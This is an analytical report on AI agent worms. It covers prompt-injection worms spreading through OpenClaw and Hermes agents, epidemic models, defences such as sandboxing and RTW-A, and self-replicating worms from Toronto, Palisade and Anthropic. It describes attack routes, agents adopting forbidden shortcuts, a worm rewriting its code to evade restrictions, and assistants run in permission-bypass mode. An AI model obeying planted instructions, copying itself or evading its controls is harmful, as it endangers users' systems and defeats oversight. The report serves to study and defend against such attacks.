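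The skill route succeeded in 82 per cent of trials, compared with 55 per cent for direct text and 51 per cent for web pages. It succeeded 90 per cent of the time even against GLM-5, which resisted the other two routes fairly well. The 82 per cent figure may be somewhat high, because the researchers list pre-installed skill packages among the scripted parts of the experiment. The trials may therefore not have fully tested whether an agent would choose to install the skill.

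The payload made less difference on average, with success rates of 69 per cent for collecting details, 62 per cent for wasting resources and 57 per cent for the command channel. But when GLM-5 received the text directly, the attack succeeded 62 per cent of the time with the payload that collected details and 16 per cent with the command channel, a gap too large to put down to chance in 50 trials each. The results for individual models therefore don't support the researchers' conclusion that success depends entirely on the route.

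Repeated attempts raised the attack's success rate, but by less than they would have if each attempt were independent. The attack succeeded against Kimi-K2.5 in 22 per cent of first attempts and in 40 per cent of cases within three attempts. With independent attempts, the second figure would have been about 53 per cent (1 − 0.78³). Against GLM-5, the success rate rose from 48 to 56 per cent, when independent attempts would have raised it to 86 per cent.

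In a separate set of 90 trials, the researchers restarted infected agents five times, and the planted text was still in the file after every restart. The agents ran the payload on 78 to 90 per cent of restarts, depending on the route.

### Longer chains and a second framework

To see whether the worm could keep spreading, the researchers followed 90 chains of agents for up to five hops. Chains that used skills averaged 4.8 hops and those that used web pages averaged 4.1, so many of them probably ended only because the test stopped at five. Chains that used direct text averaged 3.0 hops. Each model weakened the wording when it rewrote the message, so an order from a coordinator could become a suggestion from a colleague. Each further hop by direct text succeeded 74 per cent of the time.

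These chains appear to have used Minimax-M2.5, the default model in the experiments and the easiest to infect. With Minimax, direct text had succeeded in 96 per cent of the single-step trials, so the fall to 74 per cent shows roughly how much repeated copying reduces the attack's success rate. Chains of Kimi agents would presumably have been shorter.

The researchers also adapted the worm to Hermes Agent, a framework made by Nous Research. Hermes checks new skills against more than 65 rules, and it blocked the original payloads every time. It also loads only a short description of each skill at startup, so a malicious skill has no effect until a conversation leads the agent to open it. After the researchers rewrote the payloads to get past the checks, the attack succeeded in 57 per cent of 60 trials with Minimax, compared with 91 per cent for the skill route on OpenClaw.

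The researchers left out the web route because Hermes refuses to fetch pages from local and private network addresses. An attacker's page would normally have a public address, so this doesn't show that Hermes would resist the web route in practice.

### How far the worm would spread

*AgentWorm* estimates how the worm would spread among all 40,000 copies of OpenClaw. It assumes that each infected agent contacts k others in every cycle and infects a share p of those still uninfected. With k = 5 and p = 0.63, one agent causes 5 × 0.63 = 3.15 new infections in the first cycle.

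The paper calls this number R0, but R0 as defined earlier is the total number of infections one agent causes before somebody cleans it. A cycle is only one round of contacts, and an agent may stay infected for many cycles. If owners clean 5 per cent of infected agents per cycle, an infection lasts about 20 cycles on average.

Cleaning removes a share γ of infections per cycle, and a cleaned agent can catch the worm again at once. The researchers convert both processes into continuous rates:

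βc = ln(1 + kp)

γc = −ln(1 − γ)

The logarithms are there because growth compounds. One infected agent becomes 1 + 3.15 = 4.15 infected agents after one cycle, and ln 4.15 = 1.42 is the continuous rate that produces this growth. The infected share of all agents, i, then follows an equation of the same form as the one for Agent Smith:

di/dt = βc·i(1 − i) − γc·i

The share settles where new infections and cleaning balance:

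i = 1 − γc/βc

With 5 per cent cleaning, γc is 0.051 and the infected share settles at 1 − 0.051/1.42, or about 96 per cent. With 50 per cent cleaning, γc is 0.693 and the share settles at about 51 per cent. The infected share here doesn't depend on the total number of agents, so it is the same whether OpenClaw has 40,000 copies or 500,000.

| Contacts per cycle | Cleaned per cycle | Early growth per cycle | Steady infected share |
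|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5% | × 3.94 | 96% |
| 5 | 50% | × 2.08 | 51% |
| 1 | 5% | × 1.55 | 90% |
| 1 | 50% | × 0.82 | none |

The last row shows an outbreak that dies out. With one contact per cycle, 100 infected agents become 163, and cleaning half of them leaves about 82. The next cycle leaves 66, and the number keeps falling. In general, the outbreak ends if (1 + kp)(1 − γ) is less than 1.

This result depends on when owners clean their agents. If they clean half of the original 100 but miss the 63 that caught the worm during the same cycle, 113 remain infected and the outbreak grows. A company that searches for infected agents once a day could easily miss the newest infections, because they are likely to be the hardest to find.

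*AgentWorm* concludes that frequent cleaning alone can't prevent a large outbreak, but its equations don't quite support that. With five contacts, cleaning more than 76 per cent of infected agents per cycle would end the outbreak. Whether this is feasible depends on how long a cycle lasts, which the model doesn't specify. A company that controls all the agents centrally might be able to clean three-quarters of the infected ones every week, but not every ten minutes.

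In the earlier version of the calculation, Zhang and colleagues assumed that infected agents were never cleaned, so the worm eventually reached every agent even with one contact per cycle.

### Weak points in the forecast

The success rate of 63 per cent counts only agents that ran the payload, but carriers spread the worm without running it. Across the five models, an average of 73 per cent of agents passed the attack on. Using that figure raises new infections per cycle from 3.15 to about 3.7, and for Kimi-K2.5 from 2.0 to 2.75. The steady share changes little, because at five contacts the worm is far above the threshold with either figure. The difference matters much more when a defence blocks the payload, because a calculation based on the success rate would then predict no spread, even if carriers were still passing the worm on.

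Other assumptions push the forecast upwards. Real chats, unlike the quiet ones in the laboratory, contain messages from people and other agents, and somebody might notice an agent asking other agents to change their settings. The researchers accept that the worm would spread more slowly and succeed less often outside the laboratory. The model also assumes that a cleaned agent can be reinfected at once, but an owner who has just dealt with a worm might well change the settings that let it in.

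The five contacts per agent are an assumption, and so is the idea that any agent is equally likely to contact any other. If six agents share one chat and belong to no others, the first infected agent can infect at most five, and its later messages reach only those same agents. The worm could leave the group only if one of them also belonged to another chat. Real networks contain many such groups, so early growth could be fast within a group but slow across the network.

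*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulates spread among assistants that can't message one another. Each works for one person, who asks it to read, write or edit files. An assistant reads a poisoned report and stores part of the attack in its memory. Later, when its user asks for a new document, it sends the draft to the attacker's service, which inserts a fresh copy of the attack. The new document can then infect a colleague's assistant. Because the service supplies a clean copy each time, the assistant has to store only a short instruction.

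In the 36 simulated workplaces and households of the main dataset, assistants received an average of 1.2 to 4.6 files from others, depending on how busy the setting was. That is apparently the total for a whole run of 10 to 20 time steps, far below five contacts per cycle. Yet in larger simulations with GPT-5.6 Luna, a much newer model than those in *AgentWorm*, the attack reached 60 to 80 per cent of assistants, in chains of up to eight hops. So a worm can spread widely in a simulation even if the agents aren't in constant contact and run on a newer model. Blocking assistants from sending files to unknown outside services would stop this version of the attack. An attack that relied on the assistants' memory alone lost some of its content at each hop.

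A worm-like process could also start without an attacker. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, suggest that one agent might find a forbidden shortcut on its own and that others might copy it from messages or shared files. They gave agents a half-finished task in which another model had already begun to break the rules, and told them to continue. In four test set-ups, between 40 and 95 per cent of runs ended in a prohibited action, compared with 0 to 5 per cent on normal tasks. The experiment supplied the unsafe work directly and tested one handover at a time, so it measured how easily agents adopt a bad plan, but did not test whether the plan would spread by itself.

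Their model also allows an agent to notice the problem and correct itself. Agents in *AgentWorm* never corrected themselves once the text was in their instructions. Self-correction may be more likely when the unsafe plan is only part of the current conversation.

### Trials of defences

The researchers tested defences on the four models other than Nemotron. Without any defence, the attack succeeded 65 per cent of the time on these four. The researchers began with warnings written into the agent's instructions, taken from guides and templates that OpenClaw users had shared. General advice to be careful with outside content cut the success rate to 55 per cent. Telling the agent to treat messages and web pages as data, not instructions, cut it to 53 per cent. The strongest warning, which specifically forbade changing the instruction files at an outsider's request, cut it to 37 per cent.

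The data-not-instructions warning seemed to help attacks by the skill route, which succeeded in 75 per cent of trials, compared with 65 per cent under the general advice. Each figure comes from only about 60 trials, so the difference could be due to chance.

The warnings were weak because they were in the same file as the planted text. An infected agent treated both as equally authoritative and tended to follow the more specific one. In the epidemic model, with five contacts per agent and a 5 per cent cleaning rate, cutting the attack's success rate from 65 to 37 per cent lowers the steady-state share of infected agents only from 96 to 95 per cent. With a 50 per cent cleaning rate, the same cut lowers it from 52 to 34 per cent. Warnings therefore help more when owners also find and clean infected agents quickly.

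Next the researchers restricted the commands an agent could run, either to a short list of harmless ones or to none. No payload ran, so the attack's success rate fell to zero by the paper's definition. But 75 per cent of agents still changed their instructions and 70 per cent still passed the attack on, compared with 79 and 76 per cent without the restriction. The restriction didn't cover the separate tool that OpenClaw uses to edit files. If each infected agent had five contacts and passed the worm on 70 per cent of the time, it would cause 3.5 new infections per cycle. If the attacker later found a payload that needed no commands, every infected agent could run it.

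Sandboxing stopped the worm for every model, route and payload. A sandbox is an isolated environment whose changes do not reach the host system, so an agent could alter only its own copy of the instruction file, and the framework loaded the clean original at the next session. This defence didn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

The result applies only to a sandbox that keeps the real files out of reach. According to OpenClaw's documentation, sandboxing is off by default. An owner who turns it on can give sandboxed tools write access to the agent's real folder, which would presumably let the worm change the instructions. OpenClaw's *Workspace access* describes a partial safeguard, which limits this to read-only access in sandboxes that the framework requires for guests. Another option sandboxes group chats but not the agent's main session, so an attack that arrived in the main session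 could still reach the real files.

Sandboxed agents may also still be able to communicate. Wu and colleagues ran two copies of a coding agent's software in separate containers, a common form of sandbox, and passed data from one to the other over the network that the containers shared by default. Turning off the receiver's network connection stopped the transfer. OpenClaw's default sandbox has no network connection.

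Few owners seem to use these controls. In April 2026 the researchers collected 104 OpenClaw configuration files published on GitHub. None of the 82 usable files had the sandbox turned on. Three restricted commands, but none of those came from the 14 active deployments or the 36 backups of users' own settings. Of the 36 backups, 29 required a login to reach the agent. A login keeps strangers from controlling the agent directly, but it doesn't block messages from other agents in a chat the agent has already joined.

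The count of zero may understate how many people use the sandbox. People who publish their settings on GitHub may not be typical. The survey also searched for a different setting name from the one in OpenClaw's current documentation, so it could have missed some users unless the name has changed since April. Even so, low use would be unsurprising because the sandbox is off by default. One owner reported spending 20 to 30 minutes a day approving commands and went back to an older version to avoid it.

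### A worm that crosses frameworks

The worm needed a separate version for Hermes Agent, but *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, published in May 2026, describes an attack that moved between different frameworks without changes. In that study, Zha and Wang tested three open-source frameworks and withheld the frameworks' names while the developers worked on fixes.

Zha and Wang first built a program to search each framework's source code for places where stored text is later fed back to the model. It found 31 such places. In 26 of them, the framework presented the text to the model as a user's request, and in the other five as standing instructions. Models followed planted text more often when it looked like a user's request, though Zha and Wang describe the difference only as "high" against "lower" compliance.

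The attack mainly used task notes that agents reread on a schedule. An agent reads a poisoned message and records some of it in its notes. When it next checks the notes, it acts on the planted text and posts a message that other agents read. The time between scheduled checks largely determines how fast the worm spreads, and this interval is the length of one cycle in the epidemic model. Rewriting had shortened the direct-text chains on OpenClaw. Zha and Wang report that wording designed to survive summarizing kept more of its effect than ordinary wording, but they give no figures.

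The worm made three hops within each framework and three across frameworks, and nobody had to do anything after the first message. In one test, an agent with few permissions infected another that could run programs, and the second agent then used its greater access to carry out the attacker's orders. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both now old, complied every time. The study doesn't give the number of trials, so these results show that the attack is possible but not how reliable it is.

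Removing an agent's permission to send messages stopped it from spreading the attack, but the agent stayed infected. If it lost only the permission to write files, the infection didn't persist, but the agent still passed the attack on. Only removing both permissions stopped both problems, and that left the agent unable to do its job.

Zha and Wang propose a defence called RTW-A, which controls the order in which an agent does things instead of banning any of them outright. A lasting infection needs three events: outside text enters a file, the model later reads the file, and the agent then does something risky. In symbols,

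W(f) ≺ R(f) ≺ A

where f is the file, W is the write, R is the read, A is the risky action and ≺ means "happens before". RTW-A tries to break every such sequence somewhere:

- The agent can't change its core instructions while it is running.
- The framework labels any file that contains outside text, and refuses to show it to a model that still has permission to do risky things.
- New memories wait in a separate store until they pass fixed checks on their source and form. Free-form instructions fail these checks.
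- After the model reads a message or web page from outside, the framework blocks risky actions or asks a person to approve them.

Because the framework enforces these rules, the model doesn't have to recognise an attack. Zha and Wang prove that no worm can complete the sequence, provided that the framework monitors every relevant read and action, labels survive restarts, the starting files are clean, and only something outside the model can remove a label. The guarantee would fail if an overlooked tool could read files without a check, much as OpenClaw's file-editing tool got round the restriction on commands.

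The rule about outside messages could slow down work, because RTW-A counts sending a message to another agent as a risky action. For the wholesaler's payments agent described earlier, a person might have to approve both the payment and the reply for every invoice. If that person approves requests without reading them, the rule no longer protects the agent. Zha and Wang report that RTW-A blocked all their attacks on one of the three frameworks without disrupting legitimate work, but they don't say how many ordinary tasks it delayed or refused.

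## Worms that carry their own AI model: the Toronto and Anthropic experiments

The AI worms described so far can infect only AI agents, and most of them rely on an outside model provider, which can close the accounts involved if it notices an attack. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, by Jonas Guan of the University of Toronto and colleagues, describes a worm that has neither limit. It breaks into ordinary computers and runs its own language model on the more powerful ones. Anthropic has since tested whether a similar worm could run on cheap household devices.

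### How the Toronto worm works

A conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry encrypted hundreds of thousands of computers in 2017 through a known flaw. A patch had been available for months, and installing it was enough to stop the worm. The Toronto worm instead uses an open-weight model to work out a new attack for each machine.

Language models need a lot of computing power, usually from graphics processors (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. The researchers used a 2025 model that fits on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, without retraining it. Millions of GPUs of this class have shipped, and many companies, cloud providers and research centres own them.

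When the worm captures a machine with a suitable GPU, it installs a copy of the model there. Most office computers and cameras are too weak to run the model, so worm copies on these devices send their questions to a captured GPU machine and act on the answers. If that machine is busy or goes offline, they switch to another. The researchers conclude that the worm has no single point whose removal would stop it. But the worm copies on weaker devices need at least one GPU machine within reach, so a defender who disconnected every captured GPU machine would leave them unable to plan new attacks.

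Each attack follows the same order. The worm maps the network, picks a machine and lists the services running on it. It then tries to run commands on the machine and, if necessary, to gain administrator rights. Once it has control, it copies its files to the machine, installs the software they need and starts a new copy of itself.

At every step, the worm calls the model several times, each time for a narrow task. One call proposes a plan and another removes anything that has already failed. Further calls choose an action, summarise the result and judge whether the attack is making progress. After several failures in a row, the worm tries a different suspected flaw, and if that also fails, it moves to another machine.

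The researchers divided the work this way because small models lose track of long tasks. Without this structure, the model tried to gain administrator rights on machines it hadn't yet entered and kept repeating attacks that had failed. The surrounding software stores findings outside the model and supplies advice when relevant, such as guidance on databases after a database error. It can also look up published security flaws. Copies of the worm share the passwords they find and reserve targets so that two don't attack the same machine.

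Much of the worm's ability therefore comes from software that people wrote, and an attacker would have to write something similar. The researchers have withheld important parts of their software. They also did not give the worm a way to hide.

### Fifteen runs on a vulnerable network

The researchers tested the worm on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including Linux and Windows servers, workstations and connected devices. They planted at least one flaw in each machine, using both documented software faults and general weaknesses such as default passwords and careless settings. The machines had no antivirus or monitoring software. In each of 15 runs, the worm started on one machine, with no information about the network, and spread for seven days without human help.

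| | Average per run | Share of 33 machines |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws correctly identified | 31.3 | 95% |
| Machines under administrator control | 23.1 | 70% |
| Machines running a new copy of the worm | 20.4 | 62% |

The worm exploited an average of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70 per cent. The paper gives the share of the network as 73.8 per cent because it divides 23.1 by the 31.3 flaws identified. The new copies infected other machines in turn, and the chain of copies reached 5.1 generations on average and seven at most.

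Single attempts were less reliable than these totals suggest. The worm identified the right flaw in 82 per cent of attempts and gained administrator control in 44 per cent. In two-thirds of the failed break-ins, the model found the flaw and picked a suitable technique but wrote faulty code, for example with mismatched quotation marks.

The worm made up for this by trying again, often from a different copy. After a week it still didn't control 30 per cent of the machines. If every attempt had an independent 44 per cent chance of success, five attempts on each machine would capture about 94 per cent of them, so some machines must have been much harder than others. The worm did worst at attacking web applications, gaining administrator rights on Windows, and entering machines that required a password found elsewhere.

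Once the worm controlled a machine, it started a working copy 88 per cent of the time. The researchers had given the model ready-made installation tools because it made many mistakes when writing the steps itself. Multiplying the two rates (0.44 × 0.88) implies that about 39 per cent of attempts produced a new infection. Under the simple formula R0 = c × p, a copy would need to attack at least three vulnerable machines for R0 to exceed 1.

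A real network would also contain many machines without a usable flaw. If only one machine in 20 had such a flaw (an invented figure), p would fall to about 2 per cent and a copy would need to reach more than 50 machines. The researchers acknowledge that they tested how well the worm attacks vulnerable machines, not how well it finds a few of them among many secure ones.

The number of infected machines in the Toronto runs rose in roughly a straight line and then levelled off, whereas early growth in the epidemic models is nearly exponential. The small size of the network may explain the difference, since 20 copies competing for 33 machines soon run out of easy targets. Testing whether the worm can grow exponentially would require a larger network.

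The 15 runs did not fully test whether the worm can sustain itself on captured GPUs. To run several networks at once, the researchers answered all the worm's calls to the model from a shared pool of GPUs. In a separate test, the worm installed and ran the model on a GPU machine in 22 of 32 attempts. The evidence that the worm can sustain itself on captured GPUs therefore combines two tests. The researchers add that a real outbreak might spread more slowly if many copies had to share one GPU at the start.

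The researchers also set up three machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training ended. The worm received public information about these flaws while it was running, and it gained administrator control in 41 of 67 attempts. For two of the flaws, a single document containing exploit instructions was enough. The model turned published instructions into working attacks without anyone changing the worm, though it did not discover anything itself. Companies often take weeks to install a patch, and a worm of this kind could start using the flaw in the meantime.

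The worm sometimes rewrote its own code to get round restrictions on the machine, although nobody had instructed it to. The researchers therefore could not trust its logs and checked each machine independently. They also placed the barriers around the network in the software that runs the virtual machines, where the worm had no access. Sandboxing worked against *AgentWorm* because it also kept the barriers out of the worm's reach.

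### Earlier tests of self-replication

Researchers tested whether a model could copy itself before anyone combined self-copying with breaking into other machines. In December 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai told two open-weight models, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, to make working copies of themselves. According to Live Science's *AI can now replicate itself*, one succeeded in five of ten trials and the other in nine of ten. When files were missing or programs conflicted, the models often worked around the problem, for example by restarting the system. But they already had access to the computers, so the trials measured skill at installing software.

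Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, tested whether agents could also break into a server before copying a model to it. The agents had to find a flaw in a web application, extract login details, and install the model and its supporting software. Qwen3.6-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 33 per cent of attempts while running on a single GPU. A larger Qwen model succeeded in only 6 to 19 per cent. Each copy could then attack another server, but at a 33 per cent success rate, it would need to find at least four similarly vulnerable servers for R0 to exceed 1.

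Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded in 81 per cent of attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 33 per cent, but they copied Qwen, an open model, rather than themselves. Commercial developers keep their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, on their own servers. An attacker could still use a strong commercial model to plant a weaker open one, though the provider might notice and cut off access. A year earlier, the best commercial results were 6 per cent for Anthropic's models and zero for OpenAI's, according to an expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*.

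### Anthropic's tests on household devices

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that within a year AI might be able to take over "the entire internet" with "a persistent botnet", according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026). *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), a Russian article, reports that he estimated 6 to 12 months and put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. On 12 October Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous uses of AI, published experiments on how such a botnet might work.

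The team studied what it calls a weight-based replicator, a worm that installs a model's weights and the software to run them on each new machine, then uses the model to continue spreading. The Toronto worm needs an expensive GPU to run its model. Anthropic asked whether poorly protected household electronics could be used instead.

One experiment used 15 unbranded Android TV boxes that cost about $55 each. None had more than 4 gigabytes of memory, too little to run Google's Gemma4-26B-A4B model, so the team divided the model among all 15. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* reports a combined speed of 0.39 tokens per second, so a reply of 100 tokens, or about 75 words, takes more than four minutes. The boxes were on one local network, and boxes in different homes would exchange data more slowly.

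A second experiment tested whether a small model, the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B, could get an AI model running on unfamiliar hardware. It succeeded on eight of nine types, which ranged from small hobbyist boards to Apple computers and data-centre chips. Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech report on the study, says the model's success rate began at 45 per cent and rose to between 61 and 84 per cent when each generation left notes for the next on what had worked and what had failed. The notes allowed later copies to improve without retraining.

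The experiment closest to a worm used eight computers on Google's cloud service that imitated Android devices. An agent had to move from one to the next and install a running model on each. The open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. It was the only open-weight model in the test to complete the sequence on its own. (Some news reports say that "GLM-5.2 and stronger models" completed it, which presumably refers to commercial models as well.)

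Two features of the test made this much easier than a real outbreak. First, every device had a debugging port that accepted commands without a password, so the agent did not have to break in. Second, GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server throughout, because its 744 billion parameters take up more than a terabyte, far too much for a TV box. It installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on the devices. Switching off the server would have stopped the spread unless Llama could take over, and none of the small models tested could complete the sequence unaided.

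Anthropic acknowledged both points. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026) quotes the company calling the result an "upper bound on real-world success." Gulf News' *AI could soon copy itself across smart TVs, home devices, Anthropic warns* reports that the company also said its experiments did not show an autonomous AI system spreading across real household devices.

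The open port in the test was partly realistic. Some cheap TV boxes ship with the same port open and no proper login, and a real botnet called Kimwolf spread through such boxes. Standard Android keeps the port closed until the user turns it on, so the test may represent the cheapest boxes fairly well but not most other devices.

### The Kimwolf estimate

The Kimwolf botnet infected more than two million devices at its peak, according to Tom's Hardware, while Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* says more than 1.8 million. Anthropic based its estimate of how much computing power an AI botnet could gather on a fleet of about that size.

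If every 15 devices shared one copy of Gemma4-26B-A4B, two million devices could run about 133,000 copies. At 0.39 tokens per second each, the copies would produce about 52,000 tokens per second. Anthropic estimates that this is equivalent to the output of roughly 40 Nvidia H100 chips, which a company could fit into a few servers. The speed was measured on devices sharing one local network, so devices spread across the Internet would probably be slower.

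Setting up each new copy would also be slow, whereas a conventional worm can install itself in seconds. Anthropic estimated that, at the speed of the TV boxes, the work would take 28 to 51 hours for Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours for Gemma. It based these estimates on the number of tokens the job requires, which works out at about 100,000 to 210,000 for Gemma.

Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of agents' working time, even at 28 hours per device. The elapsed time would be much shorter, because the agents would work at the same time and their number would keep growing. If each copy of Gemma set up one more every 71 to 150 hours, the botnet could grow from one copy to 133,000 in about 17 doublings, or 7 to 15 weeks. That is a best case for the attacker, in which every installation works, vulnerable devices are always within reach and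 nobody removes any infections.

Removing infections would make a large difference against a worm this slow. *Anthropic предупреждает* says that internet providers cleared 92 per cent of Mirai infections in 14 days by isolating infected customers, which would halve the number of infections about every four days. At that rate, a botnet that doubled every six days would shrink, while one that doubled every three days would still grow. A moderate improvement in the speed of small models or of the defenders could therefore determine whether the worm survived.

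The 40-chip figure also doesn't measure how much harm the botnet could do. Mirai's devices had very little computing power and still made large websites unreachable. Two million devices could do the same with or without a language model. A worm would need the model mainly to get into new kinds of device, and would not need it on every machine or all the time. Tom's Hardware describes a hybrid in which conventional code does the routine work and a model deals with unexpected problems. The Toronto worm already works partly like this, since its ready-made tools handle routine steps and its copies on weak machines carry no model.

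Amodei's warning about the entire Internet therefore goes well beyond what these experiments support. They make a slow botnet of insecure devices plausible in the near future, but don't show how it would get past the better-protected systems that most of the Internet depends on. Anthropic said it is uncertain what form replication will take. Cybernews quotes three possibilities from the post: a "digital slime mold" on insecure devices (the only one these experiments concerned), a powerful model that breaks into data centres quickly, and a model that cheats people out of computing credits.

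### The projection for the end of 2026

Anthropic projected that models with up to 30 billion parameters could become able to replicate on their own by the end of 2026. It extended the past trend in small models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, until it reached the level of GLM-5.2. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, the company expected small weight-based replicators to follow soon after. The projected date is for the ability itself, and a worm that works on real devices would come later.

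The projection is based on one successful model, GLM-5.2. A somewhat weaker model might also be capable enough, in which case small models would reach the threshold earlier. But a small model could match GLM-5.2 on the index and still do worse at long installation jobs on unfamiliar hardware. Even if the projection is right, a model of this size would still need several TV boxes and take days to set up a copy, unless small models also become much faster.

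Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, would have expected the danger around the summer of 2027, but he says in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that Anthropic may know things about the latest research that he doesn't. The gap between the two dates is small compared with the uncertainty in either.

On more powerful hardware, small models had already gone further. The 27-billion-parameter Qwen in the Palisade Research tests broke into a server and copied itself a third of the time. The Toronto worm kept spreading for a week with a model that fits on one GPU. Both had supporting software built for the task, and both attacked machines with planted flaws. How soon small models become dangerous therefore depends on this software as well as on the models, and trends in benchmark scores don't reflect it. An attacker with good software and access to GPUs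 would not have to wait for a small model as capable as GLM-5.2.

### Which objections the experiments answer

Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech has studied Internet worms since the early 2000s and co-wrote *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*. He told Engadget that he expects self-replicating models to appear but doubts they will take the form Anthropic describes. The four sets of tests address some of his objections, partly because each set left out different things.

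| Test | How the model gained access | What it installed |
|---|---|---|
| Fudan | It already had access | The same model |
| Palisade Research | Planted flaws in web applications | Qwen, whichever model led the attack |
| Toronto | Planted flaws of many kinds | The worm's software, plus the model in a separate test |
| Anthropic | An open debugging port | A much smaller model than the one in charge |

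Bailey criticised Anthropic for making access trivial. Anthropic's researchers left out the break-in because earlier work had shown that small models could exploit flaws, according to *Anthropic предупреждает*. The Toronto runs support this reasoning, since the model chose and carried out attacks on many kinds of machine, but the Toronto researchers had planted the flaws it exploited. Jamieson O'Reilly, the security specialist who advises OpenClaw, made the same complaint about Palisade Research's tests. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he compares such test environments to "soft jelly" and says the results might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. None of the experiments shows how these worms would perform against active defenders.

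Bailey also said that "self-replicating" is the wrong word. He expects an AI botnet to install a small program on each device, not a complete copy of itself, and that program would take instructions from elsewhere. This fairly describes what GLM-5.2 did and the Toronto worm's copies on machines without GPUs. It doesn't apply to the Toronto tests on GPU machines or to the Qwen copies that Palisade Research produced, where the new machine received a full model. The difference matters for containment because a complete copy can keep planning attacks after it loses its connection, while a copy that depends on a remote model can't.

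He also argued that adaptability is not new. Mirai ran on many kinds of device, though a person had to prepare a version for each type of processor. He accepts that a model could automate this work but thinks Anthropic failed to show it convincingly. Anthropic's hardware tests do show a small model completing part of the job on eight of nine types. The Toronto worm is stronger evidence because it also had to choose its attacks. Both results fit Bailey's view that AI will change the cost of attacks more than their nature. Expert attackers could always tailor an attack to one company, but each attack took them time. The Toronto researchers estimate that each extra victim adds nothing to their worm's cost, because the victims supply the computing power.

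The Toronto results count against Bailey's claim that an AI botnet would have to retrain its models to change its code and behaviour, as some conventional worms do to avoid detection. The Toronto worm generated different attacks for different machines and sometimes rewrote its own code, without changing its model. The researchers did not test whether these changes would hide it from security software.

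O'Reilly's objection that a skilled attacker would avoid sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new victim, because somebody would notice, remains unanswered. At one gigabit per second, each transfer would take more than 13 minutes. Anthropic suggested that infected devices could download the weights from public sites instead, and that many would not need a model. This would reduce the large transfers between victims, but copies of the worm without a model would have to keep sending questions to a machine that has one. One more download might not stand out in a company whose engineers regularly download large models onto GPU servers, but a camera that starts exchanging long messages with a GPU server probably would.

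### GPU servers as targets and fuel

By Anthropic's figures, one H100 chip does as much work as about 50,000 TV boxes. A worm that captured a single GPU server would therefore gain far more reasoning power than from a whole town's household electronics, and it could set up new copies much faster. Anthropic warned that future worms could target the processors in data centres, although The Korea Times notes that Anthropic's experiments did not show a model replicating through commercial data centres.

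Companies may run their own AI models to keep customer data in-house or to avoid depending on an outside provider, but to do so they buy GPU servers, the hardware that such a worm needs. The worm would gain from capturing these servers even if the servers held no valuable data.

Suppose a freight broker uses two GPU servers to read shipping documents. A worm enters the network through a camera with a default password, finds one of the servers and installs its own model there. Copies of the worm on office computers then start sending questions to that model. The document service slows down, and the engineers at first assume the firm has more documents than usual. When they discover the worm, they can stop most of its planning by disconnecting both servers, but the firm can then no longer process documents automatically. If the worm has also reached a GPU server at another company, its copies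 may be able to switch to that one unless the broker also blocks their outside connections.

Nobody else can switch off the model for the broker. When an attacker uses a commercial model over the Internet, the provider can refuse requests, limit their number or suspend the account. None of this works on a model running on a captured machine. The developer of an open-weight model can withdraw it from a download site, but existing copies will still work. Training the model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much either, because anyone with the weights can undo that training. Canal told Engadget that in EquiStamp's tests with the safety group FAR.AI, almost any method available online could remove a model's safeguards.

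*Personality self-replicators* describes how agents like those in OpenClaw could spread by copying only the text files that hold their instructions and memory, which is far easier than moving a model. Such a copy is small enough to pass unnoticed, but unlike a worm that carries its own model, it needs access to one somewhere else. If the copies use a commercial provider, it may be able to stop many of them at once, as long as it can tell them apart from ordinary customers. If a copy uses a company's GPU server instead, only that company can cut it off.

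## Spread outside the laboratory: poisoned packages, agent forums and the attack on Hugging Face

Attackers have already spread malicious software among people who use AI agents, but in the best-documented outbreaks ordinary code copied the malware. Most of these cases involved npm, a public registry where programmers share packages of JavaScript code. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Satoshi Matsuoka, a computer scientist at the Japanese research institute RIKEN, compares them with the laboratory attacks. The attackers sometimes used AI systems as tools and sometimes hid malware in them. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents themselves attacked another company, breaking in after reading one another's messages.

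### Poisoned packages and extensions

In July 2025 an attacker misused an access token to put a malicious instruction into an official release of Amazon Q, an AI coding assistant. The instruction told the assistant to delete users' files and cloud resources. Amazon's update channel distributed the instruction, so it didn't have to copy itself to reach many people. A syntax error stopped the malicious code from running, and Amazon replaced the release. Matsuoka regards this as a near miss because the attacker's mistake protected users, rather than any limit on what the assistant could delete.

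A month later attackers put malicious code into Nx, a tool for building JavaScript software, in an attack that researchers call s1ngularity. The code collected passwords and keys from developers' computers and published them in repositories under the victims' accounts. It also looked for AI assistants from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. When it found one, it tried to start the assistant in a mode that bypassed permission requests and have it search for sensitive files. The assistants did not spread the attack. Nobody had tampered with their models, so checking the models would not have helped. Any program running on the computer could have given the assistants instructions.

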